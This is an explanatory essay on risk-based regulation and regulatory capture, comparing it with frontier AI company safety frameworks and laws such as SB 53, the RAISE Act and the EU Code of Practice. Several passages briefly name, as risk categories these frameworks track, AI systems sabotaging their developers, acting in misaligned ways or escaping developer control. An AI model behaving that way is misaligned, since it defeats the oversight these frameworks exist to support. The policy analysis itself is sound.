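# Known weaknesses of risk-based regulation and whether frontier AI safety frameworks share them

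## How risk-based regulation works and what AI frameworks take from it

In risk-based regulation, public authorities set duties or direct their supervision according to the assessed probability and impact of harm. A food inspectorate, for example, might visit a busy restaurant kitchen every six months and a shop selling wrapped sweets every few years. Environmental, workplace, banking and pension regulators in many countries adopted the approach during the 2000s. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have published policies with a similar structure, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have turned such policies into legal duties. Scholars of regulation have documented how risk-based regimes go wrong in finance, environmental protection and health. Whether AI frameworks go wrong in the same way depends first on which parts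 they share with those regimes.

### More rules than inspectors

Inspectorates nearly always have too few staff to enforce all their rules. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) points out that no regulator can enforce every rule in every firm all the time, so officials have always been selective. A risk-based framework makes the selection explicit and gives it a method. The regulator starts from the risks it wants to manage and works back to the rules.

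In Britain the main push for risk-based regulation came from the Hampton Review of 2005, *Reducing Administrative Burdens*, which the businessman Philip Hampton carried out for the Treasury. Margot Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) quotes its main principles, which are that regulators should use risk assessment to concentrate resources where they are most needed, quickly find the few businesses that persistently break the rules, and intervene only when there is a clear case for protection. Hampton wanted fewer visits to safe firms, both to free inspectors for the dangerous ones and to save the safe firms time and money.

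Hampton endorsed the frameworks that four British bodies already used, including the Environment Agency and the Financial Services Authority, and recommended that all the others follow their example. By 2010, according to Black and Baldwin, every British regulator had a statutory duty to organise its inspections, advice, data collection and sanctions by risk. Regulators abroad also borrowed from one another. Australia's prudential regulator based its model on the Canadian and British ones, and Portugal's environmental inspectorate combined an Irish framework with a Dutch one.

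Black and Baldwin wrote just after the banking crisis of 2007–9, when many people in Britain had concluded that risk-based supervision had failed to protect the public from the banks' collapse. They treat it as one strategy that regulators use alongside others, and did not recommend abandoning it. They judge a regime by how well it performs five tasks: detecting bad conduct, developing tools to respond to it, enforcing those tools, assessing whether they work, and modifying them.

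### The elements of a regime

The frameworks that Black and Baldwin compared differ considerably in complexity but share five elements. An imaginary agency that supervises several hundred chemical plants can illustrate them.

The agency first sets its objectives, which determine what it counts as a risk. For example, it might choose to protect drinking water and leave noise to the local council. It would then rate a noisy plant as low risk if the plant didn't pollute the water.

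The regulator next sets its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it is prepared to accept. An agency that cannot monitor every plant accepts some spills, whether or not it admits this publicly. Black and Baldwin describe the choice as extremely challenging and observe that politics often determines it. They use the term political risk for the danger that a regulator will tolerate a level of failure that ministers, newspapers and the public will not.

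The agency then assesses how likely an accident is at each plant and how bad it would be. Most regulators consider both inherent risk and management and control risk. Inherent risk comes from the nature of the business and, in environmental work, from its location, so a plant with large tanks beside a river has a high inherent risk. Management and control risk comes from how the firm is run, including its compliance record, and can increase or reduce the inherent risk. Some assessments are highly quantitative, while others, as in British food safety, depend on the judgement of experienced officials. Firms in England and Ireland often carry out the quantitative environmental assessments of their own sites, and the regulator in Portugal can hire a third party to do the assessment.

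The reliability of a risk assessment depends on the data behind it. Regulators can use past figures to estimate the probability of frequent accidents. When accidents are rare or the danger is new, they face uncertainty, meaning that nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities. Black and Baldwin note that regulators use the vocabulary of risk in both situations.

The agency then turns the assessment into a score. Three categories (high, medium and low) are common, though Britain's Financial Services Authority used fifteen. A score lets officials compare a refinery with a paint factory, but it can hide whether the assessor was certain or guessing. Most regimes record only the present level of risk, but Canada's banking supervisor also required its staff to state which direction the risk was moving and how quickly.

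Finally, the score determines where the resources go. The plant by the river, with its large tanks and two past spills, gets a high score and an inspection every quarter. A small, well-run plant on an industrial estate gets a low score and may be inspected once in five years. Black and Baldwin concede that resources do not always follow the scores in practice, but linking the two is a main reason for having a framework. They also warn against treating the framework as a neutral technical instrument, because at each step somebody chooses what to look at, what to measure and how much failure to tolerate.

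### Rules that companies write for themselves

Hampton's reforms concerned how officials enforced the state's rules. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite had earlier gone further, proposing in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) that companies write the rules themselves. Braithwaite argued that governments could not afford enough inspectors and that general rules fitted individual firms badly.

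Under enforced self-regulation, a company writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state can punish breaches. In Braithwaite's version, the government orders each company to draw up rules for its own circumstances. A public agency approves the draft or sends it back if it is too weak. The company then sets up and pays for an internal compliance group that is independent of the managers it checks. Public inspectors spend most of their time making sure that this group does its work. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency. A breach of the company's rules is a breach of the law, and a court can punish it. Braithwaite's article also lists the scheme's weaknesses.

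Ian Ayres and Braithwaite developed the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which places enforced self-regulation on a ladder of strategies. Self-regulation by industry is the rung below it, and ordinary state rules with increasingly automatic punishment are above it. The government offers the lighter arrangement first and tells industry that it will move up the ladder if firms abuse their freedom. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed the same pattern for a single offender, in which officials begin with persuasion, move on to warnings and fines, and revoke the firm's licence only as a last resort. In both cases, the gentler methods depend on a credible threat of harsher ones.

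Meta-regulation is a related term for supervising a company's internal controls rather than its conduct directly. An inspector practising it checks how often the company samples the water from the plant's drain, who reads the results, and what the managers did the last time the results were bad, instead of taking a sample. Braithwaite's public inspectors do this when they audit the compliance group. But a regulator can supervise internal controls without having approved any company's rules, so meta-regulation and Braithwaite's model need separate names.

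### Three things called "risk-based"

People in AI policy use "risk-based" for at least three different practices, and a mistake in assessing risk has different consequences in each. In the first, every firm has the same duties, but the regulator inspects firms with higher risk scores more often. A firm wrongly given a low score is not inspected. In the second, the law sets different duties for different risk tiers, as the EU AI Act does with its category of "high-risk" systems. If a product is put in too low a tier, the company responsible for it may have no duties. In the third, a company manages its own risks and decides how much to spend on precautions. If it scores a danger too low, it may release a product without the necessary safeguards, and outsiders may never learn that it scored the danger at all.

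Kaminski divides the field more finely, by legal ancestry, into four models. The quantitative model, in which agencies measure harms and usually weigh them against costs, developed in American administrative law between the 1960s and the 1980s. The democratic oversight model comes from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental impact statement to be published before a project begins so that the public can debate it. The British model, which comes from Hampton, allocates a regulator's resources by risk. In the fourth model, enterprise risk management, companies organise themselves to find and reduce their own risks, sometimes with state encouragement.

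The models can conflict. A company that must publish the faults it finds may search for them less candidly, so the openness of the environmental model can weaken internal risk management. Kaminski also shows that one tool can belong to several models. An impact assessment may be a document for public debate, a light substitute for a licence, or an internal management exercise, and lawmakers seldom state which they intend. In her view, most AI risk regulation follows either enterprise risk management or a light version of the centralised British model. She thinks the draft EU AI Act clearly derives from the latter, and also from product safety law.

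### The company frameworks

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company is to strengthen its safeguards. The company checks whether a model has reached a threshold by running capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon. The main safeguards either prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, or stop users from getting dangerous help from the model.

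Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The policy has four thresholds. The first covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. The second, which is stricter, covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it when it can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth covers automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly accounts for much of a doubling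 in the pace of AI progress, meaning two years' progress in one. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The original policy also committed Anthropic to pausing when safeguards were not ready, but the February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

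OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented new route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools available to them in 2021. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models behind these levels. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices line up with the new laws. This second document has risk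 tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) explained that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, is based on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no countermeasures. To set a level, staff work out the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identify the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. The September 2025 version had levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, meaning conduct by the model that its developers did not intend. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety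 Framework v3.1*, the new version merges the last two areas and adds a governance section. It also adds Tracked Capability Levels, a further set of levels in certain domains. Under the September 2025 version (Google DeepMind, 2025), staff identify risks, analyse the model's capabilities and then determine explicitly whether the risk is acceptable, a sequence familiar from Black and Baldwin's work.

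Companies have begun to report models and trends at the upper thresholds. OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model had not reached the threshold. Later that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic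 had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even where its policy did not require it.

### The laws

The first American statutes adopted the framework as their central requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds the same four duties in all of them: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it at least in redacted form, assesses the risks of its models and takes measures to reduce them.

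California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by its scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it lets developers set the thresholds themselves. Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state, by deadlines that depend on severity, and the law protects whistleblowers.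 Developers must disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, but they do not have to use one. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. It closely resembles California's law, but gives developers a shorter general deadline of 72 hours to report a safety incident. CSIS lists it as one of the few schemes without whistleblower protection. An early version of the bill required third-party evaluation, but that provision met fierce opposition, and the signed law requires only disclosure. Illinois has since approved a similar bill, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation.

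The EU AI Act of 2024 sets tiers of duties for both AI systems in particular uses and general-purpose models. For AI systems, it bans a few practices outright, places demanding requirements on a high-risk category that includes many uses in hiring and education, and leaves most of the rest with light duties or none. For general-purpose models, it adds duties when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, whereas in finance it means the danger that failures spread through the whole system. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models.

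A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter calls for a framework much like the ones providers already had. Signatories define their own tiers for each systemic risk, but the Code's conditions, which METR reproduces, require the tiers to be measurable, to be based on model capabilities, and to include at least one higher tier that the model has not reached. The European regime covers more kinds of harm than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

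### Who does which job

All five of Black and Baldwin's elements reappear in the company frameworks, although the last one takes a different form. Regulators use scores to allocate inspectors among sites, while companies use thresholds to decide on safeguards, security staffing and sometimes a release date.

The larger difference is that under a voluntary framework the company does the regulator's job as well as its own. In a public regime the regulator chooses the objectives, decides what risk to accept, checks the assessment and sends the inspectors, while the firm runs its plant and obeys the rules. Anthropic's detailed written procedure is a clear example of the voluntary approach. The company's experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment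 is adequate and on what the company will develop or deploy. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to existing risk, including that from competitors' models, the board and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Outside reviewers read some of the reports and publish their comments, but the company makes the decision.

The laws return part of the regulator's job to the state, mostly the later stages such as enforcement. California can punish a developer for breaking its own framework, as in Braithwaite's scheme, but no Californian agency has to approve the framework first. The table compares the five elements, and the three features that come from enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation, with their AI counterparts.

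| Element | In a public regime | In a voluntary AI framework | In SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The regulator decides what it is protecting | The company chooses which threats to track, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks | The American laws define catastrophe by deaths and damage; the EU regime adds harms to society and rights |
| Risk appetite | The regulator decides what to tolerate, under political pressure | The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Developers set their own thresholds or tiers; the Code puts conditions on the tiers |
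| Assessment | The regulator, the firm or a contractor estimates probability and impact | The company runs capability evaluations, with some outside testing | The developer assesses its own models; California and New York make outside evaluation optional |
| Scoring | Categories such as high, medium and low | Capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical | The developer's thresholds; "systemic risk" status and risk tiers in the EU |
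| Link from score to response | Riskier firms get more inspections | More capable models get stronger safeguards and security | The developer must carry out the measures in its own framework |
| Approval of the company's rules | A public agency approves them or sends them back | The company's leadership approves them | SB 53 requires publication, without prior state approval; Code signatories send theirs to the EU's AI Office |
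| Punishment of breaches | Agencies and courts | The company's own procedures | State attorneys general; the European Commission |
| Supervision of internal controls | Public inspectors audit the compliance group | Boards, trusts and reviewers whom the company selects | Mainly incident reports, disclosure and, in California and the EU, whistleblower protection |

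## Who defines the risks: industry influence on what the rules cover

Every risk-based regime starts with a decision about what counts as a risk, and the officials who make it usually know less about the industry than the companies they regulate. Suppose the agency that supervises chemical plants needs a list of substances to monitor. Its staff cannot tell which of several thousand compounds are dangerous, so they ask the plants' own chemists, who recommend twenty. The list may be excellent, but if the chemists left out a solvent that would be expensive to contain, inspectors will not test for it and plants will not be scored on it. Later disputes will be about how to measure the twenty substances, and anyone who asks about the solvent will be told that the list is a technical matter.

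Regulatory capture occurs when an industry acts to steer regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. It can do this by influencing how risks are defined. AI is a likely place for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that favour it: rapid innovation, a wide gap in knowledge between companies and officials, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. But every industry has a stake in its own regulation, so a stake alone is not enough to distinguish capture from ordinary consultation.

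### What counts as proof

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that as the commission grew older, it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss object in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that the letter shows only what one interested observer expected.

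Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test for claims of regulatory capture. Anyone who alleges capture must state what the public interest is, specifically enough for someone else to refute. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that a firm profits from a rule isn't enough, because firms can also profit from officials' mistakes and from good rules. Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring evidence of intent will exclude some real cases. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct American airline regulator, the closest case, but doubt that even it meets the test.

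An industry can bring about the change by lobbying, with letters, meetings, donations, job offers and threats to sue. It can also do so through an outlook it shares with officials, which James Kwak calls cultural capture in a chapter of the same book. Officials who deal with an industry every day pick up its assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing. Once they sort dangers into the industry's categories, they will overlook what the industry overlooks, without being asked to. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test here, so a change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if firms worked to produce it for their own benefit and the public lost by it. This is very hard to document.

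The scholars who developed capture theory in the mid-twentieth century worried about established firms using regulation to keep competitors out. More recent complaints mostly concern firms weakening the rules or their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Both kinds of capture vary in degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off than with no regulation, so evidence of industry influence isn't by itself a reason to abolish a rule.

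### The banks and Basel II

The most closely studied case concerns bank capital, the money, mostly from shareholders, that a bank must hold against losses. Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money, so a small cut in the requirement can be worth billions to a large bank. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from rich countries, writes the international rules. When it set out to replace its 1988 accord, it said it aimed to keep at least the existing level of capital in the banking system, make competition more equal, and cover risks more comprehensively. *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) argues that Basel II, the accord the Committee agreed in 2004, met none of these aims.

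Lall's explanation is that the large international banks reached the Committee before other interested parties did. A former chairman of the Committee had co-founded their lobby, the Institute of International Finance, and William McDonough, who chaired the Committee from 1998 to 2003, was a close friend of the institute's managing director. Before negotiations began, the institute formed a steering group to advise the Committee on the new accord. It wanted large banks to set their capital with their own internal models, and it had persuaded the Committee's members by mid-2000, although economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve had published doubts. Small banks and developing countries learned of the plan from the second draft in 2001. By then, an officer of an American community banks' association recalled, the approach was "already set in stone". In a later trial calculation,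 American regulators found that minimum capital would fall by an average of 15.5 percent at the banks that would use their own models.

The treatment of credit derivatives, contracts that pass the risk of a borrower's default to someone else, shows most directly how lobbying can decide what the rules cover. The Committee had proposed a specific capital charge for the risks of these contracts. The derivatives industry's trade association replied that losses on them had been minimal, and the Committee dropped the charge in September 2001. After the financial crisis, a former member admitted to Lall, "We went too far on capital relief for the trading book", meaning the assets that banks hold for trading. The former member explained that the industry had convinced members that the instruments needed less capital, and that the crisis proved the industry wrong.

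*Transnational regulatory capture?* (Young, 2012) used archives and interviews to study the same negotiations and reached a more cautious conclusion. Lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee, but access did not always bring influence, and influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Private financial firms sent about 70 percent of the 443 comment letters in two rounds of consultation, according to the Green European Journal, and civil society groups sent only a handful. These counts don't show how much either group influenced the rules.

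Both can be right, because Lall concentrates on provisions where the outcome contradicted the Committee's own aims, while Young warns against extending the verdict to the whole accord. The derivatives charge comes close to passing the test. The Committee had stated the public interest itself, and dropping the charge, as the trade association had asked, moved policy away from it. A member attributes the decision to the industry's arguments, which the members seem to have believed. *The Political Economy of Basle II*, a paper from the G24 group of developing countries, calls this "a capture of minds" and regards it as the most perfect form of capture because it is the least visible. To detect it, the paper proposes comparing where regulation applies with where markets fail, and suspecting undue influence where the two differ. A mismatch is worth investigating, but it doesn't show what caused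 it. In *Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis*, Macartney, Howarth and James (2020) similarly complain that research on banks since 2008 too readily treats outcomes that favour banks as evidence of capture.

### An oil spill and cotton dust

Many people consider the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster an obvious case of industry influence over an environmental regulator. The drilling rig exploded that spring and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Officials at the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency in charge, had disregarded the risk of a catastrophic spill, and some of its inspectors had been socialising with the managers they were meant to inspect. A *Wall Street Journal* columnist called the agency a "rubber stamp for BP".

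Carpenter and Moss find the accusation that the industry influenced the agency plausible but unproved. They compare it to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrelling with his son a few days earlier, which makes the son a suspect but isn't enough to convict him. The public interest in preventing such a spill is easy to state. The friendships show that the industry had an opportunity to influence its inspectors, but not that the agency once took blowouts more seriously or that the companies talked it out of doing so. If the inspectors simply came to share the managers' confidence in the rigs, the companies may never have made a request, and there would be no evidence of one to find.

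Carpenter and Moss are equally sceptical of the opposite accusation, that firms wanted to keep a rule. American textile companies stopped asking for changes to a workplace limit on cotton dust once the large firms had complied with it. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that those firms now valued the limit as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, the general difficulty of changing American law, or public support for the limit would explain just as well why the companies stopped asking.

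### Europe's shrinking list of systemic risks

The EU's Code of Practice specifies which systemic risks providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models must assess, and this list changed under pressure during drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, named six risks. The second, in December, divided the list into systemic risks, which every signatory had to assess, and optional "additional risks for consideration". Large-scale illegal discrimination stayed compulsory until the third draft, in March 2025, made it optional. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* lists the four remaining compulsory risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

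Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states about the second draft. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that both companies asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to move to the optional list. The third draft made this change and required providers to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

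5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter whose signatories include the Ada Lovelace Institute, sets out and disputes the reasons the drafters themselves gave. One was that violations of rights arise mainly in the products that other firms build on a model, so those firms should deal with them. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, had made much the same point about the second draft when it called for a list of risks "that can be effectively mitigated at the model level". Limiting the list in this way also determines which firms pay for the precautions. The letter's signatories replied that the Act requires providers to assess risks throughout a system's life, whatever duties other firms have.

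The drafters also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. But according to the letter, only one of the company frameworks they cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. If officials start from those frameworks, they also inherit the companies' omissions, even if no one lobbies for them.

The legal dispute is about what makes a risk systemic. The drafters held that a systemic risk must result from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Discrimination does not obviously qualify, since much weaker systems also discriminate. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this reading too narrow and pointed out that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. Legislators who had negotiated the Act also objected in a letter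 to the Commission. The Act partly supports both sides, because its definition refers to risks specific to advanced capabilities while its preamble lists broader harms.

Companies also had better access to the drafters than their critics did. Nearly four hundred organisations took part, but only model providers, almost half of them American, attended special workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory found that participants in the general meetings submitted questions through an app and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them to expect only minor changes. This resembles the community banks' late arrival at Basel. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics*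 (2025), some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but said that its speed and the technical knowledge it required made it hard to follow.

The campaigners also objected to the consultancies that helped the Commission run the process, and prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One consultancy, Wavestone, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. This part of the campaigners' case is weaker, because insiders said the consultants' work was organising meetings and summarising comments, and a professor of public management told the campaigners that business ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest.

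Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the European case has a documented change in policy and documented industry action in favour of it. The legislators' letter states the public interest, though that statement is disputed. The evidence for causation is the weakest. The drafters had created the optional list before Google and Microsoft asked them to move discrimination onto it, and the identical wording shows coordination or a common source, but not that the request caused the change. The drafters also needed companies to sign a voluntary code, and Meta's chief lobbyist had threatened to stay out unless the text changed significantly. The US government was pressing the Commission as well. Industry pressure likely contributed, but nobody has isolated its share.

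The final Code, published in July 2025, kept the short list of systemic risks. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* describes the Code as an attempted compromise, because fundamental rights stay off the list but developers must also look for other systemic risks themselves.

### Bargaining over American bills

In California, the bargaining changed companies' duties more than the risks covered. State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, then convened a group of academics and industry experts whose report became the basis for SB 53. An official California State Assembly analysis calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch", with transparency as the main tool. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure requirements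 with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

The industry's preference is documented, and the law ended up closer to it. Whether policy moved away from the public interest depends on what the law is compared with. SB 53 requires less than SB 1047 would have, but SB 1047 never became law, and Californians now have more protection than they did before SB 53. At worst this would be weak capture. The evidence also doesn't show that companies caused the change, since the governor rejected the stricter bill and the expert group recommended the lighter approach. Removing third-party evaluation clearly weakened New York's RAISE Act, but the order of events doesn't show whose objections persuaded Governor Hochul.

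Companies have since begun to draft federal proposals. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a national framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). CSIS observes that the state laws, with their published safety frameworks, are already a model for a possible federal bill. A structure that began as company policy could thus reach Congress through state laws in California and New York.

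Anthropic acted less publicly, circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress that *Politico* published in October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if a very large harm was foreseeable and imminent, and only if that harm came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under that wording, the government could not block a model that was about to set off a financial crash, however large the losses. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Some state AI laws would also lapse.

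Safety advocates reacted angrily and compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members had introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that Anthropic's version was weaker because it set no standards for the outside evaluators and made a dangerous model much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The FRONTIER Act also has limits. It defines a critical safety incident broadly, and three of the four triggers require no harm, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the government could still act only on large events.

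Anthropic acted, and its critics have a definite idea of the public interest, but no law changed as a result of the company's draft, so the case fails the test. The timing also differs from that of Basel II, because opponents saw the text while it was still a proposal. The same may be true of a Senate bill now in preparation. Semafor reports that AI companies and advocacy groups are both commenting on its text, which the public will not see until later.

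### Categories that companies dropped

A company that writes its own safety framework can change the list of risks without lobbying anyone. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It had also adopted new criteria, which required a tracked harm to be plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

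In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its categories. It also removed a passage on cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. The policy gave no explanation, but GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The same revision added sabotage by AI systems and divided chemical and biological weapons into known and novel kinds.

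Carpenter and Moss's test doesn't fit these changes, because a company that edits a voluntary policy has not diverted any public regulation. OpenAI at least stated its reasons, which outsiders can dispute. Anthropic gave none, so outsiders can only guess whether its staff had weighed new evidence or wanted a simpler document.

Public rules can restore a risk category that a company has dropped. The EU's compulsory list includes harmful manipulation, as well as radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI left persuasion out of the document that it alone controls, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the new laws in mind, covers exactly the four dangers on the EU list, including manipulation. Company frameworks can also shape public rules, as they did when the European drafters used them as a starting point.

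### What the companies know

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews about industry influence on American AI policy, held with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through academic research in 10. Most of the experts feared that regulation would be too weak, and the use of regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews.

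Several interviewees described how an argument about risks becomes a technical one. A former congressional staffer compared it to arguing about strategy with the military, which has far better statistics and can always produce more. A technology ethics researcher complained that the focus on generated text and images diverts attention from police and military uses of AI. In seven interviews, people said that the standing of technical experts and celebrity executives makes officials more receptive to their views. But no interviewee suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes in finance.

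Most of those interviewed did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy. They gave 14 different goals for regulation, which shows how hard it would be to agree on a public interest from which to measure a shift in policy. The study is also small and predates SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, takes a harsher view. They searched news coverage of major AI events and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, which the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* likens to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports are good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but they rarely contain enough evidence to show that a particular rule would otherwise have been different.

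Keeping companies at a distance would also deprive officials of information, because developers know things about their models that nobody else does. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. *Regulatory capture and quality* supports this argument with a formal model in which an interest group can shift a regulator's preferences toward its own. The prospect of doing so gives the group a reason to produce useful information, so making the regulator immune to capture is not generally the best policy. In practice, though, companies provide information and advocacy together. The former staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They gave Congress real expertise, mixed with points that suited their employer.

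Companies also sometimes ask for stricter rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for regulation that would shut out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would have many other interests to fear, from lawyers to universities. This is a fair answer to the older theory of capture, but it doesn't address the worry most of Wei and colleagues' experts had in mind, that companies will weaken the rules. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence on whether they will. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the company broke with other technology firms over a bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. A month after the leak, its chief executive proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026)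 that would include mandatory testing, evaluators embedded inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

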